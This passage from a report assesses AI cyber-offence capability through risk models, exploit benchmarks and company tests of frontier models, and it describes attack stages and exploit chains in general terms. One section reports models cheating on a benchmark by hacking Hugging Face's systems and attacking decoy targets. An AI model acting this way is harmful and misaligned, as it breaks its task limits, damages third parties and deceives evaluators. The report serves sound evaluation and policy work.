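With the invented figures, if neither the attacker nor the model can find new flaws, an attacker who depends on new exploits never succeeds. But an attacker who can also use stolen credentials still succeeds with a chance of 0.135, down from 0.137, so inability at discovery reduces the risk by about 1%. Known flaws also let an attacker skip discovery, because somebody else has already found them. The inability argument is only strong if every route to the harm passes through the stage in question and the attacker can't manage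 that stage without the model.

The argument from inability is now hard to make for the leading models in any case. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%. Developers could in principle argue that a model can't stay hidden or run a long campaign, stages that attackers can't avoid as easily. But tests of those abilities are the least developed, so a low score would be weaker evidence that the model lacks them.

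### Estimating the risk in dollars

Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on risk because they thought it would suggest a rigour the field did not have. A year later, a team led by the safety organisation SaferAI tried to quantify the risk anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)*, one of the project's companion papers, gives the good reason that a prediction using a word like "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong.

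Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each estimates yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

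The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, with either/or branches where more than one technique would work. This structure also includes the number of attempts and the size of the harm, both of which the worked example leaves out.

The team first used incident reports and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. It then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Finally, the team repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible yearly damage.

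The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine supplied estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies by an experienced criminal group. That exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate fell. The simulated experts thought the tools would sometimes mislead or slow skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled the averages down. These decreases are more likely an artifact of the method than a real effect of AI on attackers.

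There are broader reasons to be cautious about the simulated experts' figures. Both groups estimated the small-company scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well on the chance of success at each step but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed with one another about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

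Their results by stage can't settle whether a threshold should depend on exploits or on operations, because the results partly depend on how the team built the risk models. AI helped most with initial access, with running malicious code on the victim's machine, and with the final damage, all of which fall under operational deployment. But the team sometimes set reconnaissance and resource development, which includes most vulnerability discovery and exploit development, to a 100% chance of success. They reasoned that an attacker who failed at these stages would never start the attack. Any help from AI at these stages then appears as a better chance of success at a later step, or as more attempts.

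SaferAI also finds that bottlenecks move as AI improves. In the small-company scenario, attackers without AI fail more often at privilege escalation (gaining wider rights on a machine) than at lateral movement (spreading to other machines). With the AI of late 2025, the order reverses, because AI helps a lot with privilege escalation and little with lateral movement. Getting in is the second-biggest obstacle both without AI and with late-2025 AI, but it matters less for an attacker with a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. If this is even roughly right, a company that ties its threshold to today's bottleneck will have to keep checking whether it is still a bottleneck.

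In the comments under SaferAI's post, a reader objected that the approach misses the most important effects. Attackers may launch far more attacks once an attack becomes profitable, and defenders may spend more once they start losing money. The reader suggested showing experts the AI model and asking them to estimate the total damage instead. SaferAI conceded that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static, since each uses a single figure for attacks per attacker and doesn't capture how behaviour might change after the first attack. But it replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. The reader may well be right about how to estimate the total, but choosing a stage depends on the breakdown, which SaferAI had not yet checked against real incidents.

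### Worms and the case for exploit development

The strongest published case for a single bottleneck concerns only worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They argue that the most damaging ones depend on "elite exploits", which work against software on more than 10 million systems, need no action from the victim, and give the attacker a high level of control. They think developing such an exploit is much harder than all the other work of building the worm put together.

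Their main evidence is what followed the leak of the National Security Agency's exploits. Within two months, attackers had used them in two huge worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, so the other steps evidently did not delay those attackers for long. But both attackers were probably states, and a lone hacker might have found those steps harder.

The two GovAI researchers estimated the risk by combining attackers' capability and willingness with the likely damage. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. In the scenario, an openly released model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Expected damage from the first major worm attack rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their median estimate of the chance that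 at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 about tripled.

Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed widely about some of the inputs. One question was the probability that at least one group of about ten experienced hackers would release such a worm within a year if it could. Halstead and Righetti's own estimate was 4%. The median estimate was 60% among experts, only four of whom answered, and 90% among forecasters.

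The survey is also already dated. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an open version of a model like Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach that level.

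Halstead and Righetti's argument supports a threshold on discovery and exploitation together, since an elite exploit requires both, but not on discovery alone. It also covers only part of the danger. Even NotPetya could spread without its exploit, for example by using stolen login details. Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm might do similar damage with several weaker exploits, or by getting users to click on something, and that such worms could justify an earlier threshold. They also say that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure need a much broader range of skills.

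### From estimates to a common threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to turn this kind of estimate into a minimum standard for all companies. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Like SaferAI, they multiply the chances of success at successive phases. They assume an attacker can get in by either phishing or exploiting a flaw. They then adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model.

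On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add around $67 billion in harm a year. They chose most of the inputs themselves, as illustrations, and the harm estimate is directly proportional to the $500 billion.

Two of their own figures show how uncertain the chance of success is. Multiplying the estimates for the separate phases gives a chance of about 0.084 that a whole attack succeeds. In a simulated network, the best AI model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate about seven times as high. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the simulation gives every model the same fixed way in. But multiplying can also give too low a figure when a model that does well at one phase is likely to do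 well at the next.

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their lowest proposed threshold on completed attacks rather than on the dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing a whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and test set-up fixed in advance. They define "distinguishable" by a statistical lower bound, which is meant to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run. But the bound they chose is above zero after a single success, so one lucky run would still put a model over the threshold.

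Above this level, they propose separate thresholds for finding vulnerabilities without human help and for carrying out whole intrusions against hardened targets. They would also track exploit development separately from vulnerability discovery, because models' abilities in the two have been improving at different rates.

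## Benchmarks that test one stage at a time

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. Most public benchmarks test a single stage of the attack chain and give the model whatever the earlier stages would have produced. The available benchmarks limit the choice of threshold, because a developer can't base a release decision on a stage that nobody measures or on a test where every new model gets nearly full marks.

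Benchmarks cover the stages of an attack unevenly. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve benchmarks, including its own. Five involve exploiting flaws, and the other seven cover work such as reproducing known flaws, repairing them and writing secure code. None is mainly about reconnaissance or staying hidden.

### Capture-the-flag suites

A capture-the-flag puzzle usually contains a planted flaw that the model must find and exploit to reach a hidden piece of text. It therefore tests discovery and exploit development together, but in a small program built to be solved. The format guarantees that an exploitable flaw exists and defines success in advance. Researchers examining real software have neither assurance, and they spend much of their time on leads that go nowhere.

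Scores on these puzzles have risen fast, and Cybench is now nearly solved. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models moved from apprentice-level cyber tasks (needing less than a year of experience) in 2023 to expert-level tasks (typically needing more than ten years) in 2025.

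A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A saturated benchmark still shows that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

### Google's skills tests

Google built its puzzles around the attack chain, so they cover stages that most suites leave out. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rates by skill were:

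- operational security (avoiding detection and attribution): 40%
- malware development: 30%
- reconnaissance: 11%
- vulnerability exploitation: 6%

The model did best at staying hidden (operational security), which few company thresholds mention, and worst at exploitation, which most of them mention. The team tentatively suggests that operational security tasks depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The challenges for one skill may also have been easier than those for another.

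Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows rapid progress on the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over Google's alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both without them. Google then tested the model on 13 new challenges, each simulating a whole multi-step attack, and it completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's cyber uplift level.

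These two results are more compatible than they seem. Google counts a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds once in 50 attempts at each of four skills. It would probably get credit for all four. But if an attack required all four in a row, with a single try at each, the model would succeed about once in six million attacks. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real attackers can often retry a failed step, but a model that gets credit for solving a challenge can still be far from reliable at it.

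Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports a score of 12 out of 12 for the model. The score is most likely for the older set of hard single-skill challenges, which has 12 challenges, because the whole-attack set had 13. If so, Argon solved one more challenge than Gemini 3 Pro, and the score does not show whether Argon can carry out a whole attack.

### Reconnaissance and operational security

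Outside Google's set, tests of reconnaissance are scarce. One is CyberExplorer, which puts 40 vulnerable web services on a machine and leaves the model to work out which to attack and how. The Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub, a site that collects results, lists scores from February 2026 and ranks models by the share of services for which they reported a flag, whether or not it was genuine. Alibaba's Qwen 3 ranks first with 42.5%, but its precision is 17.6%, which implies that only three of its 17 reported flags were genuine. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, ranked below it, each found nine genuine flags, or 22.5% of the 40.

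Even CyberExplorer covers only the technical half of reconnaissance. It contains no staff to research and no decision about which company is worth attacking.

Operational security is even harder to test with puzzles. A captured flag proves that the model broke in, but not that it went undetected. To measure that, testers need a defender in the simulation, and the score then depends on the defender's skill.

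### Most "discovery" tests start from a known flaw

The best-known large benchmark is *CyberGym* (2025), which contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which usually means making the program crash.

This task falls between vulnerability discovery and exploit development, because the flaw is already known and a crash is not yet an attack. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) call crash detection a low bar by the standards of vulnerability research and point out that automated testing tools without AI can also trigger bugs.

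Leading models now complete most of the tasks in this benchmark. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports an early best of 22.0%, for GPT-5, and a later score of 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The size of the jump is uncertain because the first figure comes from a subset of 300 tasks and the second from Anthropic's own run on all 1,507. Scores since then have been close together. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Scores are similarly close on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can trigger flaws in browser engines. Google DeepMind lists 88.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

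Discovery means searching code without a description of a flaw or any assurance that it contains one. *CyberGym* also tested this by running agents on 431 open-source projects, where they found 25 zero-days. This is good evidence that agents can discover flaws, but it is hard to turn into a score because nobody knows how many they missed. *BountyBench* at least scores detection separately from exploitation and repair.

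A score can also depend on skills outside the stage being tested. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting known flaws but did worse on an open-ended task that required finding a flaw in a body of code, demonstrating it and writing a good report. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. That detail matters to the person repairing the software but hardly at all to an attacker, so the lower score may not mean the model is worse at finding flaws.

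### From a crash to a working exploit

CVE-Bench contains 40 serious flaws in web applications. Early agents could exploit up to 13% of them. Lee and Brumley regard this kind of exploitation as essentially one step because the agent either gets at the data or doesn't, so a failed attempt reveals little about how close the agent came. Models still score well below the maximum on newer web tests. Google DeepMind reports WebExploitBench scores of 51.3% for Gemini 4 Neon and 37.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

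*ExploitBench* records partial progress. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with V8's normal protections switched on. The model gets a description of the flaw and the code that repaired it, which show where the flaw is. It has 300 turns per run, and Lee and Brumley count the best of three runs. They check for 16 abilities, grouped into ordered levels. The table shows, for four of the nine models, the number of flaws on which the model reached each level.

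| Level reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four models have similar scores in the first row, but only Mythos Preview scores above zero in the last. It was also the only one of the four that the public could not use.

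GPT-5.5 scores 81.8% on *CyberGym* and Mythos Preview scores 83.1%, so someone who had seen only those scores would have thought the two models about equally dangerous. The research group Epoch AI thinks people disagreed about Mythos partly because many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to saturated and so didn't show its large lead in exploit development.

*ExploitGym* is far larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and must run code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15.

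The models' ranking depends on the target. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 22 to 12 on the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three targets. A developer who tested only browsers could rank the two models in the opposite order from one who tested only operating systems.

The judge also found that GPT-5.5 captured another 90 flags, and Mythos Preview another 69, without using the flaw they had been given. The benchmark was not built to measure this. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and searched for a new one. Some of these may have been flaws in old software that the model had already learned about. Even so, a model that is strong at exploit development seems to do a fair amount of discovery as well, which makes it difficult to base a threshold on one without the other.

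### Switching the defences on

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard protections enabled. Among large public benchmarks, this test comes closest to measuring exploitation of hardened targets.

| Model | Successes with defences off | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| The other four models together | 38 | 0 |

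The defences stopped most of the exploits, including almost all of those by the weaker models. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from about 1.3:1 to more than 2:1. The version with defences is therefore better for telling a somewhat capable model from a dangerous one.

The test setups in *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* are still some way from a well-defended organisation. Both run V8 without the rest of the browser, and nobody is watching for the attack. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work an attacker would need to do to make the exploit usable in an operation and to make it work when the exact software version is uncertain. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful real-world attacks.

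### Astra's perfect score

*ExploitBench* was difficult for only a few months. When Lee and Brumley published it in May 2026, no public model could run its own code under the standard set-up. OpenAI later described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on the benchmark, with about a third as much output text. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

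OpenAI treated that result with caution because the benchmark may be contaminated, meaning that its answers, or material close to them, were in the model's training data. A high score may then partly reflect memorization. The 41 flaws are public, and people have written about how to exploit them. Lee and Brumley also put their code and full transcripts of the public models' attempts online, where developers collecting training data could pick them up.

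Lee and Brumley's grading changes the layout of memory between rounds, so an exploit with fixed addresses copied from elsewhere fails. They caught 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. But a model can also memorise a general method, as a human expert would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain.

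The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much of Astra's score came from memory, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the scoring probably differs. No whole number of flaws out of 20 makes 39.0%, so the figure must be an average over repeated attempts, whereas Lee and Brumley give full credit for one success in three. The replacement does show that Astra can exploit flaws too recent for it to have learned much about them in training, and that it is more than three times as successful at this as its predecessor.

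Replacing a benchmark every few months has drawbacks. Twenty flaws is a small sample, and outsiders can't check a set that is kept private to avoid contamination. An independent tester with unpublished tasks can help with the second problem. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

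### Tools, time and cheating

A benchmark score depends on the model's tools and budget as well as the model itself. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley sent the models reminders and encouragement during the task. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because many of its runs ended early in technical failures. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own coding tool, it exploited one flaw to run its own code, and the average cost per attempt dropped from $51 to $10. But no change of tools brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview's results.

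Extra time helps stronger models more. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit on *ExploitGym* to six hours for two models, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all of its successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. A short time limit therefore understates the best model's lead over the rest, and a safety test should not err in that direction. Mythos Preview's runs on *ExploitBench* cost about $204 each, far less than the $206,700 that Google's experts estimated for the weaponization phase of a typical major attack.

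An attacker can also use several models. The models in *ExploitGym* solved 239 tasks between them when longer runs are included, about 50% more than the best model solved in two hours. A threshold applied to each model separately doesn't account for what an attacker could do with several.

A low score may also understate a model's ability, because the model may refuse a task or give up early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the *ExploitGym* tasks on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and records of its attempts show that it often gave up after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. However, the published scores come from versions with the safety filters removed. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The scores therefore better reflect what vetted users, or people who had bypassed the filters, could do with the models than what ordinary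 customers could.

Models can also cheat on these benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on *ExploitGym*. A test of one stage thus led to a real attack that involved most of the others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models used at least three previously unknown flaws, and argues that existing benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to think they were capable of such an attack. OpenAI later built a version of the hardest tasks with decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

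### Which stages still tell models apart

| Stage | Test | What the model starts with | Scores of the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | CyberExplorer | 40 web services and no hints | 7.5% to 22.5% correct (four models, February 2026) |
| Vulnerability discovery, in part | *CyberGym* | A description of the flaw | 81.8% to 85.6% (June 2026) |
| Vulnerability discovery, in part | SEC-bench Pro | A known browser-engine flaw | 83.4% to 88.2% (autumn 2026) |
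| Exploit development | *ExploitGym* | A flaw and an input that triggers it | 34.5% to 54.8% (autumn 2026) |
| Hardened-target exploitation, in part | OpenAI's replacement V8 set | A recently disclosed flaw | 11.5% and 39.0% (September 2026) |
| Operational deployment, in part | Google's operational security challenges | A small puzzle | 40% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, early 2025) |

Google DeepMind's results allow the clearest comparison because they cover the same three models on two of these tests. On SEC-bench Pro, which only requires triggering a flaw, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score within five points of one another. On *ExploitGym*, they score 54.8%, 42.4% and 42.0% respectively. Exploit development therefore still separates Carbon from the other two, though Astra and Argon are nearly tied. The leading models' scores differ more on tests that use recent flaws in defended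 software, and OpenAI's experts have gone further by testing Astra on a complete browser and operating system.

The difficulty with discovery comes as much from the tests as from the stage itself. Models may well differ greatly in their ability to find unknown flaws in large codebases, but the popular benchmarks can't measure this because they specify what to look for.

A saturated test might still be useful as an early warning. GPT-5.5 did very well on *CyberGym* when it could hardly exploit anything in V8, and by July, a matter of months later, its successor was close to Mythos Preview at exploiting V8. If other models improve in the same order, a high score for reproducing flaws would give a developer some warning that exploit development is coming.

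## Expert tests on hardened real software

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested models on complete browsers and operating systems with their defences switched on. These tests are much closer than the benchmarks to what an attacker faces at a well-protected target. But they are much harder to check, because each company chose its own targets and can't safely describe flaws that nobody has fixed.

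### Why one flaw is seldom enough

Software makers expect to miss some flaws, so they add layers of defence that limit what an attacker can do with any single one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that one flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or changing it. Neither is much use alone, because an attacker who can change memory may need a second flaw to find out what is stored where. In a browser, the attacker must then also escape the page's isolation, which can take further flaws.

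An exploit also has to work reliably. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may get only one attempt at a target, so people who buy and sell exploits care a lot about stability. Reliability is harder to achieve when an attack chains several exploits together, because every exploit in the chain has to work. If each of four exploits works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 66% of the time. If each works 70% of the time, the chain works only about 24% of the time.

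Because attackers can practise on their own copy of the software as often as they like, a model that needs a hundred tries to write an exploit can still be dangerous if the finished exploit works nearly every time. One of Mythos Preview's exploits on *ExploitBench* worked nearly every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time.

The time an expert needs is a rough measure of how hard an exploit is to build. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, says a sophisticated exploit takes people days or weeks of work. That work can be wasted, because not every flaw lets an attacker run code. *ExploitGym*'s developers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws in their benchmark would, even with the standard defences off.

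### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published their results on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. To look for new flaws, they gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a short request to find a vulnerability. They had not trained it specifically for hacking, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

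| Target | Defences | What Mythos Preview achieved | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, known flaws | Browser sandbox and some other protections removed | Working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts | Automated test |
| Linux, known flaws, from an ordinary user account | On | Full control of the machine for more than half of 40 flaws | None after the first request |
| Linux, new flaws, from an ordinary user account | On | Nearly a dozen exploit chains of two to four flaws | None reported |
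| Linux, new flaws, from another machine | On | No working exploit after several thousand scans | None reported |
| FreeBSD's file-sharing server, new flaw | On, but ineffective against this flaw | Full control from anywhere on the internet | None after the first request |
| Every major web browser, new flaws | On | Working exploits, including a chain that reached the core of the operating system | Researchers helped to extend some exploits |

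Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts to exploit Firefox, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The gap is smaller when measured by the number of different flaws exploited. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos Preview that nearly every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Across that test and a repeat without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

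A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the repeat. Anthropic suspects it had recognised the two best flaws in the first run but used up its attempts failing to exploit them. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws are in the set. Because the sandbox was removed, the test also measures exploit development better than it measures performance against hardened targets.

Carlini and colleagues kept the defences on in their Linux tests. They started with 100 known flaws and let the model pick the 40 that looked exploitable. It succeeded in exploiting at least 21 of the original 100. The two exploits they describe in detail need a permission that most hardened machines switch off, though they report having others of similar complexity that don't need it. All of these exploits require an account on the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger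 remotely, but the system's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them, so an outsider would still need some other way in, such as a stolen password.

FreeBSD, another operating system, fared worse. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit within several hours, without help. The usual protections happened not to cover that part of the code, so the exploit broke into a real, current system but did little to test its defences. An independent company had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the newer model would mainly have saved an expert attacker some work.

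In the browser tests, the model found the flaws and built the first exploits alone, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make them more serious. One result was a web page that let an attacker write to the core of any visitor's operating system. That result might not meet a threshold that requires a model to work without human intervention, although a skilled attacker could give the model the same kind of help.

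Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests that the model helps beginners a good deal. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, and people who build AI systems for a living are not typical beginners.

### Crashes and complete takeovers

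Anthropic's cleanest comparison of discovery with exploitation comes from an internal test on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 places where the software takes in data, and testers graded the worst failure in each run on a five-level scale.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, one at the third, and no complete takeovers. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten complete takeovers of fully patched programs. Ten in 7,000 is still a low rate, and outsiders can't run the test.

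A low rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen flaws. The run that found the most serious one cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. What matters to an attacker is the expected cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

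At $20 a run, a result that comes once in a thousand runs costs about $20,000. Exploits can be cheaper. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that a Linux exploit combining a known flaw with a second one the model found cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

The model also failed against some targets. It found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Outside testers tested an early version of the model in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches, and it found no new way to escape. But they noted that its results overall were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

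Smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, are unusual because an attacker with a working exploit can take the money at once. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since the start of 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra

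By September 2026, OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra in expert-led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

OpenAI concluded from these results and its benchmarks that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and it restricted access to the model's strongest cyber functions. It did not name the browser or the operating system, or report the number of attempts, the cost, or how much the experts helped.

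These gaps matter because one route to the Critical level requires exploits for many hardened systems, without human intervention. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary of the finding describes a model that works without a person "guiding each step". That condition is looser than "without human intervention", since an expert could still choose the target or suggest a promising lead.

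OpenAI may well have stronger evidence but be unable to publish it. It also had some reason not to exaggerate, since the finding meant stricter safeguards and it had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But a company can also benefit commercially from a reputation for building frighteningly capable models.

Astra's results can't be ranked against Mythos Preview's because the targets and the amount of human help may have differed, but they show that by September a second company had a model that could build complete chains against defended software. In both companies' browser tests, the victim had to open the page, and the test ended once the exploit worked. Neither company measured how an attacker would lure the victim or stay unnoticed afterwards.

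### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos's reputation was justified, and judged flaw discovery and exploit development separately. It found a clear jump in exploit development but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even a three-month lead would be a significant advance for Mythos Preview, but the two intervals overlap, so the gap between the models is less certain than the central estimates suggest.

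The index also measures more than exploit development, since it includes capture-the-flag tests, simulated networks and one benchmark about defence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from *ExploitGym*, *ExploitBench* and the smart-contract test, but some came from attacks on simulated networks, so the seven months probably reflect some skill at operational deployment too.

Epoch also clarified that people were judging different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was about level with GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members got a considerably stronger one in April. Several people who thought the model unremarkable were therefore right about the version they had in mind.

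Discovery was harder to assess because Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest was a later version of Anthropic's crash test, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5% of the time. Epoch looked instead at the number of high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organisations published. That number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

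That is a huge rise, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. So much extra searching would have turned up more flaws even if Mythos Preview had been no better than earlier models at finding them.

The partners' own accounts have the same problem. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it also used OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This comparison is better because the organisation and much of the code are the same, but Anthropic doesn't say how much searching Mozilla did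 in each case.

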